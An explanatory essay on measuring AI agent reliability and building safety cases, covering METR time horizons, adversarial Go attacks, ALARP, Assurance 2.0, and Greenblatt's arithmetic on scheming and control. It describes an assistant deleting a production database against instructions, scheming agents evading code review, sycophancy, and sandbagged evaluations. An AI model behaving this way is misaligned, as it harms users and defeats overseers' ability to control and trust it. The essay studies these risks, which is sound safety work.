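A high average score doesn't show whether a system will perform the same way each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, meaning systems that take actions to complete a task. The tasks covered general assistant work and airline customer service. The researchers ran each task five times, and also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible in the more open-ended assistant work.

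Most of the models handled tool failures well, but some did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

Their measure of consistency for a single task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time. Four successes out of five give only 0.36. The score therefore measures how predictable an agent is, and a buyer would still want to know how often it succeeds.

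Reliability has improved in some respects. Recent models' stated confidence matches their actual success rates more closely, and the newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often. The study covered only two benchmarks, one with just 26 usable tasks, and included no deliberate attacks. Its results apply to what Anderson and Needham called Murphy's computer, where failures are accidental, and an attacker could do more damage.

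Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. In one of the incidents that Rabanser and colleagues cite, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

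Rabanser and colleagues' results do not show that unreliable systems are useless. A programmer can read suggested code and reject it, which the researchers think is why coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes. They say an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working alone.

### From 50% to 80%

METR's best-known measure of strength is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

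METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its statistical assumptions. Let t be the length of a task, h the model's 50% horizon, and β a number that says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is then

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Setting this equal to 80% gives an 80% horizon of

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the horizon by a factor of about ten. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

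The tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks, and it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more. The fitted curve also exaggerates the gap, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which narrowed the gap to a factor of about four.

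Task lengths are hard to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Reliable performance is improving quickly too. By May 2026, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026). METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. It does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be sensitive to any broken ones. But a buyer who needs a system to work almost every time would want a figure close to the 99% horizon.

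Work inside companies is less tidy than METR's original tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, models had gone from clearly below METR's bar for such work to borderline above it within a year.

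*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met its standard for employees, even though two of them lead its index of AI capabilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that companies measured on their own tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the tasks differed, we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap is due to unreliability, but it shows that a horizon measured on one kind of work may be a poor guide to another.

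### The Go programs

The board game Go provides a clear example of strength without robustness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it lost to human amateurs.

The main attack on the Go program KataGo was to get it to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs that the researchers had not trained against, and a strong human player could learn it and win without a computer's help. The weakness had not shown up in KataGo's record against ordinary opponents because they do not play that way.

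Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They studied a version of KataGo trained on examples of the attack, put another through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same attack.

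Go programs should have been easy to defend against attack, because the game's rules are exact and the programs have far more skill than they usually need. But attackers could play KataGo as often as they liked, while a company can watch for suspicious customers and block them. The weakness also matters little to someone who uses KataGo to study the game. It would matter a great deal if money or lives depended on KataGo's next game and an opponent knew how to exploit the weakness.

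### Where capability faces a strict test

Companies' claims about capability sometimes have to meet a strict standard. An AI's mathematical proof, for example, has to be right at every step. The model may fail a thousand times first, but those failures do little harm because a proof checker rejects them. Pass@k is a fair measure of what the model can do here. It is a bad measure when nobody can recognise a failure before it has consequences, as with the deleted database.

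Software falls somewhere between these cases. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues note that when researchers added more tests to a popular programming benchmark, about a third of the previously passing solutions failed. They argue that benchmarks should require a machine-checked proof that the code is right for every input. In their study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 189 small tasks and proved 15% of them correct. Another 60% passed all their tests, but the model found neither a proof nor a counterexample within its limit of attempts. AI has since become much better at such proofs, as Anthropic's work on 123 software libraries shows, so requiring them is now more realistic.

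Buyers and regulators of critical systems can be just as strict, judging a system by how often it fails rather than by its best performance. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation authority's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

A chatbot that proves a famous theorem keeps the credit even if it botches a hotel booking the next day. People are right to be impressed, since the proof shows that the model can do something remarkable. But they may then trust it with other tasks, even though the proof is poor evidence that it can book a hotel.

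### When a strength is also a danger

An attacker, like a mathematician, can often check which of a model's answers work. If a model suggests ten ways to break into a computer, the attacker can try them all and needs only one to work. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the attacker has a 97% chance of getting in. A safeguard that blocks each attempt 70% of the time therefore has less than a 3% chance of stopping all ten. In this case pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measures both how useful the model is to the attacker and how dangerous it is to everyone else.

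In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview by its hacking ability. The company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The same ability made the model valuable to defenders, and potential customers could learn from the announcement how powerful it was. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was less clear that the model had become much better at finding them in practice.

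A company may argue that its model is safe because it can't do dangerous tasks. Good results on those tasks undermine that argument, so a company that tests its own model has a reason to put less effort into bringing out dangerous abilities than the abilities it sells. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this from the published scores.

In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) draw on their experience at Microsoft to describe the wider problem. The illusion in their title is the appearance of safety that arises when people use a test result to support a claim the test didn't measure. For example, a customer-service agent may say it has issued a refund, but a tester has to check the account to know whether the money moved. Even if it did, the refund may have broken company policy.

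Palia and colleagues argue that different decisions need different evidence. One confirmed case of a model giving practical help with a chemical weapon may be enough to justify restricting it, even if nobody knows how often this would happen. Choosing between two products requires matched tests of both, and releasing one may also require evidence about its safeguards and likely users. They base this on professional experience and illustrative examples, and say it is not yet known whether their proposed way of reporting results improves decisions.

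## The case for acceptable risk in a stated setting

To an assurance engineer, a safety case shows that a system is safe enough for a particular use, not that it cannot fail. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, give the example of a satellite that uses AI to spot wildfires. Its safety requirements include identifying 95% of the active fires that its instrument picks up and raising no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. The satellite may therefore miss one in twenty of those fires and still meet its requirements, so a single missed fire would not refute its safety case.

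Somebody has to decide whether missing one fire in twenty is acceptable. British safety law has a test for such decisions, which many assurance engineers use.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The test requires whoever runs a dangerous activity to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. *ALARP "at a glance"*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that the Court of Appeal told owners to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. They may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

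The word "gross" makes this stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A summary of HSE's view by the UK's pipeline operators, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), turns it into a formula. An operator may skip a precaution if

cost / benefit > DF

where the benefit is the value of the harm prevented and DF is a "disproportion factor" greater than 1. The factor rises with the stakes, because the court also held that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should get. HSE gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save a few workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

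An operator's lack of money does not excuse it from taking a precaution. According to training slides from the Ministry of Defence (2019), the cost of a precaution includes installing, running and maintaining it, but the Health and Safety Executive ignores the size and finances of the organisation that has to pay. If a regulator applied the same rule to AI, a start-up would have to take the same precautions as Google against the same risk.

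Some risks are too high to accept under this test. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets limits above which HSE ordinarily treats a risk as intolerable, whatever the benefits.

### How drug regulators weigh harm

ALARP mainly concerns what else a system's owner should do to make it safer. Drug regulators also ask whether the benefit justifies the harm that remains. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. The drug was still just as dangerous to unborn children, but it now had a proven use that the regulator thought justified the remaining risk.

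A regulator that treated AI this way would not reject a chatbot because of one known jailbreak, but it would also want evidence of the benefit. A company that expected its chatbot to help doctors would have to show in trials that it did. Much of the case for releasing AI quickly rests on forecasts instead.

The comparison with drugs has limits. A patient who risks a drug's side effects usually hopes to benefit from it and can refuse it, whereas the victim of a cyberattack planned with an AI's help may never have used the AI. Habli and colleagues would require a safety case to show that no group bears a system's risks without getting any of its benefits. Attackers also look for a chatbot's weaknesses, so a probability of harm measured in a trial is less likely to remain accurate for a chatbot than for a drug.

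### The break-even probability

The simplest way to weigh benefit against harm needs three numbers. Let B be the benefit of releasing a system rather than holding it back, L the loss if it causes a disaster, and p the probability that it does. Release is worthwhile if

B > p × L

so the break-even probability is B/L.

Suppose that releasing a chatbot would bring £50 million of benefits, and that the disaster is a cyberattack costing £10 billion. The break-even probability is then 0.5%. If the company estimates the actual probability at 0.1%, the expected loss is £10 million and the rule favours release.

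ALARP might still require the company to do more. Suppose an extra filter would cost £15 million and halve the probability of the attack, reducing the expected loss by £5 million. The filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because its cost is three times its benefit. A regulator would still require it under a disproportion factor of 5, but not under a factor of 2.

The result also depends on whose losses count. If the company received the whole £50 million but could lose only £1 billion before going bankrupt, its break-even probability would be 5%, ten times the figure for society. A company can therefore follow the rule in good faith and still take a risk that is bad for everyone else.

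Now let the loss be £10 trillion. The break-even probability falls to one in 200,000, and mistakes in the safety case itself start to matter more than the risk it describes. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in the argument, and that if the argument is wrong, the chance of disaster is 1%. The remaining doubt alone contributes a probability of

5% × 1% = 0.05%

or one in 2,000, which is a hundred times too high. Lowering the company's own estimate of the risk would not help, because the trouble comes from the possibility that its reasoning is wrong. To justify release, the company would have to remove almost every serious doubt about the argument. For very large losses, then, the acceptable-risk standard asks for much the same thing as the survive-every-attack standard.

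Feakins and colleagues consider the extreme case of a system with a negligible but real chance of causing an existential catastrophe, where the loss appears to be infinite. They think ALARP eases the problem, because the person responsible for the risk may stop reducing it once the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss. Taken literally, ALARP would then require every precaution that lowered the probability at all, including never releasing the system. If holding the system back also carried some chance of catastrophe, the expected loss would be infinite either way, and the rule would give no answer. To apply the rule, somebody has to put a finite value on the loss or set a limit on its probability.

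The numbers will often be guesses. When inputs are uncertain, HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the decision changes. For a new AI system, the estimated benefit might be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the estimated probability of a catastrophe by a factor of a thousand. If the decision changes within those ranges, the company has mainly learned which number it needs to investigate.

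### Raising and settling doubts

Assurance engineers therefore spend much of their time on specific doubts, called defeaters. In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, developers first build the argument for safety, then look for defeaters, and finally judge whether the doubts they could not remove are small enough to accept. Until they settle a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on that one, up to the top of the safety case.

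Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply the method to part of an imaginary safety case about cyberattacks. The developer claims that it will take its AI offline within seven days if the AI makes a new type of attack possible. The developer allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the AI down. The evidence for the last step is a successful drill.

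A reviewer could attack this in three ways:

- Rebut the claim, for instance by showing that new kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks.
- Undermine the evidence, perhaps because the records of the drill are unreliable.
- Undercut the inference, by accepting that the drill worked but doubting that managers would shut down a profitable system in a real emergency.

The developer might answer the last doubt with evidence from an unannounced drill, or change the system by giving an independent body the power to order a shutdown. It might also narrow the claim, for example by promising a shutdown within thirty days, but it would then have to show that thirty days was soon enough. If some doubt remains, the developer records it, and a named person decides whether to accept the risk.

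### Eighteen doubts about a coding agent

In an August 2026 paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues try this on a larger case. Their example is an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for its robots, which work alongside people. The safety case claims that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below one in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

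The team divided this allowance between human malice, scheming by the AI and honest mistakes:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

It then developed the branch on scheming, left the other two to separate safety cases, and listed 18 defeaters. The table shows how the team dealt with five of them.

| Doubt | Response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight designed for employees may not work on an AI that writes far more code, far faster | Withdraw the claim that it works equally well on both, and claim that new checks will catch a set share of harmful changes | The team has to set the share and test the checks |
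| The agent may become more capable within the three months | Tie the claim to a stated version, set of tools and set of permissions, and retest after any change | The agent can only propose code until it passes the new tests |
| Harmful code may already be in robots that customers are using | Audit that code if the agent is caught scheming, and rely on physical limits built into the robots | Code that gets past all of these goes on the record as remaining risk |
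| Working with the agent may change how employees behave | None so far | The team rates this doubt as high in severity and thinks more evidence cannot settle it |
| Nobody has explained where the figure of one in 10,000 comes from | None so far | The target has no justification yet |

Only one of the 18 defeaters had been resolved by the end of the trial, and the team rated six as high in severity, at least for the parts of the argument those six attacked. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the claim that the agent is safe enough therefore has no support yet. The team accepted this and changed the decision for RobotCorp's managers from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence.

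The first row of the table shows why the method is useful and how easy it is to misread. The original case relied on the assumption that human reviewers could outdo the agent. Four doubts applied only to that assumption, so they disappeared when the team dropped it. The revised case is more honest, but it is not yet stronger, because nobody has gathered the evidence for the claim that replaced the assumption.

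The new claim is also fairly strict. The assumed adversary codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read all the code, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over many small changes, but it cannot alter the tools that check its work. This is close to the more modest reading of the survive-every-attack standard, which requires a system to withstand a specified attacker. But RobotCorp may let some attacks through the code checks if the physical limits on its robots make injuries unlikely enough.

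People can also narrow a claim to avoid an awkward question. Reviewers using the paper's checklist consider whether a case holds together only because somebody has drawn the boundary of the system more tightly. RobotCorp's case, for example, leaves out deliberate misuse. The team admits that in a real project, leaving misuse to another safety case might mean that they had chosen the wrong risks to study.

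### Putting a number on confidence

RobotCorp's safety case gives a probability of harm, but a manager would also want to know how far to trust that figure. A weather forecaster might say that tomorrow will be sunny and add that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. In a 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues try to work out a similar figure for the seven-day shutdown claim.

That claim depends on seven components, all of which must hold. If each has the same probability q of being true, independently of the others, then 95% confidence in the whole requires

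q^7 = 0.95

which makes q about 99.3%. With the paper's made-up sample values, which run from 60% to 90%, confidence in the shutdown claim is only about 17%. A more cautious method does not assume independence. It adds up the seven doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts come to 150%, so the method gives no confidence at all. And this is only a fragment of a safety case.

These results are partly due to the method. Each extra step lowers the confidence score, so a developer who breaks a vague argument into small steps that reviewers can check may get a lower score than one who leaves it vague. Separate arguments for the same claim could raise the score, since the claim might still hold if one of them failed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers mainly to compare versions of a case and find its weak points.

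The hardest part is getting the seven probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as a panel of experts to judge eight doubts about an existing template for a cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of the doubts a 62% to 73% chance of being justified. Its answers varied little over ten runs, but consistent answers can still be wrong. On a selection of forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities fitted the outcomes better than those from the forecasting site Metaculus, but that does not show that it can judge doubts about a safety case. People who work on safety cases are generally sceptical of such figures. In a survey of 19 practitioners that the paper cites, 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

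The difficulty matters most for the largest risks. As the £10 trillion example showed, even 95% confidence may be far too little, and nobody has a dependable way to show that 99.99% confidence is justified.

### A case for one setting

Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose a "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument for AI safety cases. It weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, connects technical claims to the people and organisations around the system, and builds on established safety practice. A complete case has an ethical argument at the top, then an argument about the whole system in its setting, and then arguments about the AI models inside it.

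One of their examples is an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of one drug can injure patients. The first version of the AI recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. After the researchers changed what the AI was trained to avoid, the figure fell to 8%. They could do this because they knew the drug, the patients and the danger involved. The new figure is still more than twice the doctors', so a hospital would have to decide whether other benefits made up for it.

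Developers of general-purpose AI usually start from what a model can do, because they cannot know every use in advance. Habli and colleagues accept part of this approach. They say developers should ensure, with high confidence, that models do not hide their behaviour during tests or undermine oversight in any setting. For other risks, developers cannot make the safety case until someone decides where the model will be used.

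RobotCorp ran into this problem when it tried to build on Google DeepMind's argument that its model was incapable of harmful scheming. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. It also concerned only severe harm, which outside reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Barrett and Bloomfield's team recommends that AI developers give customers safety arguments that treat their models as components and state the conditions under which each claim holds. Makers of parts for cars and railways already do this.

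Feakins and colleagues, also from York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Safety engineers begin by listing hazards and try to eliminate each one. If they can't, they make it less likely or less harmful, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the hazard is a model's knowledge about weapons, a developer might first look at the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then add further safeguards. Each step can have side effects that somebody must also accept. For instance, training a model to please human raters may lead it to flatter users.

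They also object to starting with catastrophes. They question whether a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. An engineer would record the fault early, while it was still easy to fix. AISI's researchers suggested that arguments about a company's culture matter mainly for weak systems, but Feakins and colleagues suggest that such arguments matter more as systems become more powerful.

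This is good advice for developing a system, but it is harder to follow for AI than for aircraft engines. An engineer can often calculate how much a thicker blade reduces the chance of a fracture, whereas an AI developer may record every training decision and still not know how much each one reduced the risk.

### The bias in arguing for safety

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the plane. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

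Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. As an example of how this bias could affect AI, Barrett and colleagues (2025) suggest that a developer might unconsciously choose test tasks that are less likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

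The field's usual reply is that defeaters give people a reason to look for bad news. Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer will argue for its own system, as a defence lawyer argues for a client, and want others to argue against it. They propose that the team first look for faults in its own case, followed by colleagues who did not work on it and then outsiders. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system might launch a missile by accident. One person involved thought the reviewers had succeeded partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

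The comparison with a court is imperfect because a court has an independent judge, while an AI company usually decides whether its own safety case is good enough. The company also controls what outside critics can see. A written dissent procedure like OpenAI's may bring objections to managers' attention, but managers can still overrule them. So defeaters reduce the bias only if critics have enough access and someone independent judges their objections.

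Barrett and Bloomfield's team also suggests testing the decision-maker by having an expert plant an error in the safety case and see whether the decision-maker finds it. The team has not yet tried this. The test would be useful even if everyone acted in good faith, because AI can now write a fluent safety case that the people who sign it don't understand.

### Who sets the threshold

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They say these groups use the vocabulary of safety engineering but drop the thresholds that gave it meaning, and that this makes it easier to put unreliable AI into weapons and critical infrastructure.

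They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed that any one person's yearly risk of death should be at most one in 10,000, with a design target of one in 100 million. Engineers also grade safety functions by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade allows up to one failure in ten, and the highest up to one in 10,000. A filter that stops 70% of dangerous requests would not reach even the lowest grade, and these grades were not designed for attackers who can keep trying until something works.

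Khlaaf and Myers West find the claims in AI companies' frameworks too vague to test. For example, Anthropic promised to show that its models would not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but gave no numerical threshold or precise definition of catastrophe.

The charge that AI researchers have lowered the thresholds for acceptable risk fits some proposals but not others. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as an intolerable risk if its yearly probability is above one in 5,000. By that standard, the example threshold of 0.1% from Clymer and colleagues would be five times too high for a one-year deployment, even though the catastrophes it covers are far deadlier. The example from Buhl and colleagues, one in ten million a year, is 2,000 times stricter than HSE's limit.

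Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger point when they ask who chose these numbers. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, elected politicians and regulators took part in that decision. No public body has set a comparable figure for frontier AI, so a company that wants to show that its risk is acceptable must first decide for itself what "acceptable" means.

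## The case for estimating risk when proof is out of reach

Even if a public body set a limit on the risk from frontier AI, companies might be unable to show they had met it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies will probably build extremely capable AI before anyone can write a high-assurance safety case for it. He therefore thinks they should publish what they know about the risk. He also thinks a company that cannot prove its AI is safe may do more good by continuing than by stopping.

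### What a company would have to show

Greenblatt's test is whether a company can show that its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He guesses that this risk would be roughly acceptable by ordinary moral standards if nothing were forcing the company to hurry. He accepts some risk partly because about 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so people die while waiting for the benefits of AI. He has some sympathy for a limit of 1%. Ideally, he says, the whole industry would share an allowance of about 0.25%, so a company that made up a fifth of the industry would get 0.05%.

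The AI he has in mind would beat top human experts at virtually any job that people can do remotely. If companies build it within four years, he thinks they have less than a 20% chance of making such a safety case.

One obstacle is theft, because a thief could run the stolen model without its safeguards. Greenblatt thinks a company would need to withstand the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 5. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund (2026) report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, thinks this level is currently impossible.

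The other obstacle is scheming. A company might have good reason to think its AI is 80% likely to be safe and still be unable to write the safety case, because it cannot rule out the other 20%. To do that, it would need evidence that looks different depending on whether the AI is safe or scheming, and a scheming AI would try to look safe.

### The arithmetic of scheming

In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts will be scheming. He could imagine lowering this to about 3% if all the evidence looked favourable, but he thought there was only about a 15% chance of getting such evidence.

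The company would still have to get from 3% to 0.25%. Let K be the number of times likelier the new evidence is if the AI is honest than if it is scheming. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds of scheming = old odds / K

Greenblatt says the company would need further evidence favouring safety by 13 to 1, because that would reduce a probability of 3% to about 0.24%. A 3% probability means odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.031, and dividing by 13 gives odds of about 0.0024. If an honest AI passed some test 99% of the time, passing it would provide that much evidence only if a schemer failed more than 92% of the time, even while trying to pass.

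The starting probability and the ceiling matter a great deal. The table shows the value of K needed for different choices of each.

| Starting chance of scheming | To reach 0.25% | To reach 1% | To reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 133 | 33 | 6 |
| 10% | 44 | 11 | 2 |
| 3% | 12 | 3 | Already below |

Two careful people could reach opposite verdicts from the same test results because they started with different guesses. Greenblatt expects estimates of scheming to remain sensitive to such guesses.

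The calculation also assigns the whole 0.25% to scheming, leaving nothing for theft or for people who use AI to seize power. But it errs toward caution by treating every scheming AI as a catastrophe. A company could instead make a control argument, accepting the 3% but showing that its safeguards would stop a schemer at least eleven times out of twelve. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 40% chance that control could not reduce risk even tenfold at a cost the company could bear. A tenfold reduction would bring 3% down to 0.3%, which is still slightly too high. If favourable evidence and tenfold control were independent, the company would have only about a 9% chance of getting both (15% × 60%), and it would still have to solve security.

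Companies could use AI to speed up the work. Greenblatt optimistically imagines one year with AIs that triple the pace of research and another with AIs that multiply it by ten. Those two years would yield 11 extra years of work, and he assumes that delays and other losses use up half. But most of the gain comes from the second year's AIs, and the company would first need a safety case showing that those AIs would not sabotage the research.

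His forecast of under 20% applies only if the AI arrives within four years, and he now expects it later. In August 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, that his median date for AI that beats humans at every job was around 2033. The four years began in 2025 and end in 2029, so companies may have more time than he assumed. However, he expects four or five years' worth of progress in a single year once AI automates AI research, which would leave little time to study the most dangerous systems.

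### The argument from less careful rivals

Greenblatt thinks that if a company stopped until it could make the safety case, the pause would last many years and the company would no longer be a serious competitor. If the company is notably more responsible than its rivals, he would rather it continued, because it could use its powerful AI to reduce the risks that other companies create.

Suppose, for illustration, that the careful company's AI adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' AI adds 8, for a total of 10%. A pause would remove the company's 2 points, but if its safety research was also making its rivals safer, their share might rise. The total risk would increase if their share rose to 12 points, but fall if it rose only to 9. Whether a pause makes the world safer therefore depends on how much the company's work helps its rivals avoid disaster. Nobody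 can measure that directly, and the company has a reason to overestimate it.

Anthropic used similar reasoning when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

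But any company can make this argument. Greenblatt applies it only to companies that are notably more responsible, but he expects the leaders of other companies to reason the same way. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five carry on. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and offer nothing in return.

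A company that relies on this argument could at least be required to admit it. When METR proposed safety policies of this kind in 2023, it said that a developer who continued for this reason should tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Greenblatt's way of counting risk would also help. He counts all the risk that a company's AI imposes, even if a rival's AI would have caused the same catastrophe anyway, just as three people who shoot a man at the same moment have each committed murder. If a company published this figure beside its effect on total risk, it could not hide a large risk from its own AI behind a small effect on the total.

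### Reporting the evidence

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt proposes that a company instead compile all the important evidence it has about catastrophic risk now and in the near future. This would include security breaches, misaligned behaviour, broken commitments, employees' opinions, and risks that it lacks the evidence to rule out. The company could even leave the final risk estimate to its readers. Outside experts with no conflict of interest would review the report and say whether the company's redactions had removed key evidence.

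Like Leveson, he thinks that asking people for a safety case biases them towards calling the system safe. This bias is especially harmful if the company will go ahead whatever they find. A risk report may also play down bad news, but its stated purpose is to give the best arguments on both sides.

Anthropic's experience shows why a company might have to report uncertainty. In May 2025 it activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that a particular risk was low. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months of further work, including a randomised trial, still produced no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

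Greenblatt raises the objection that, with the evidence so unclear, a risk report lets a company go ahead without a good reason to think its AI is safe. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. He wants them to say openly when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and suggests that a risk report could contain a safety case for outsiders to criticise. But he expects that making safety cases the main demand would mostly produce bad ones, and he doubts that a bad safety case would alarm people into acting.

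### Risk cases

Clymer and colleagues propose that a regulator read the developer's safety case alongside a risk case, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. The two sides would ideally answer each other several times and meet in person, as happens at US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees. The regulator could fund competent red teams to ensure that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions the same pairing as a remedy for safety cases that leave out important threats.

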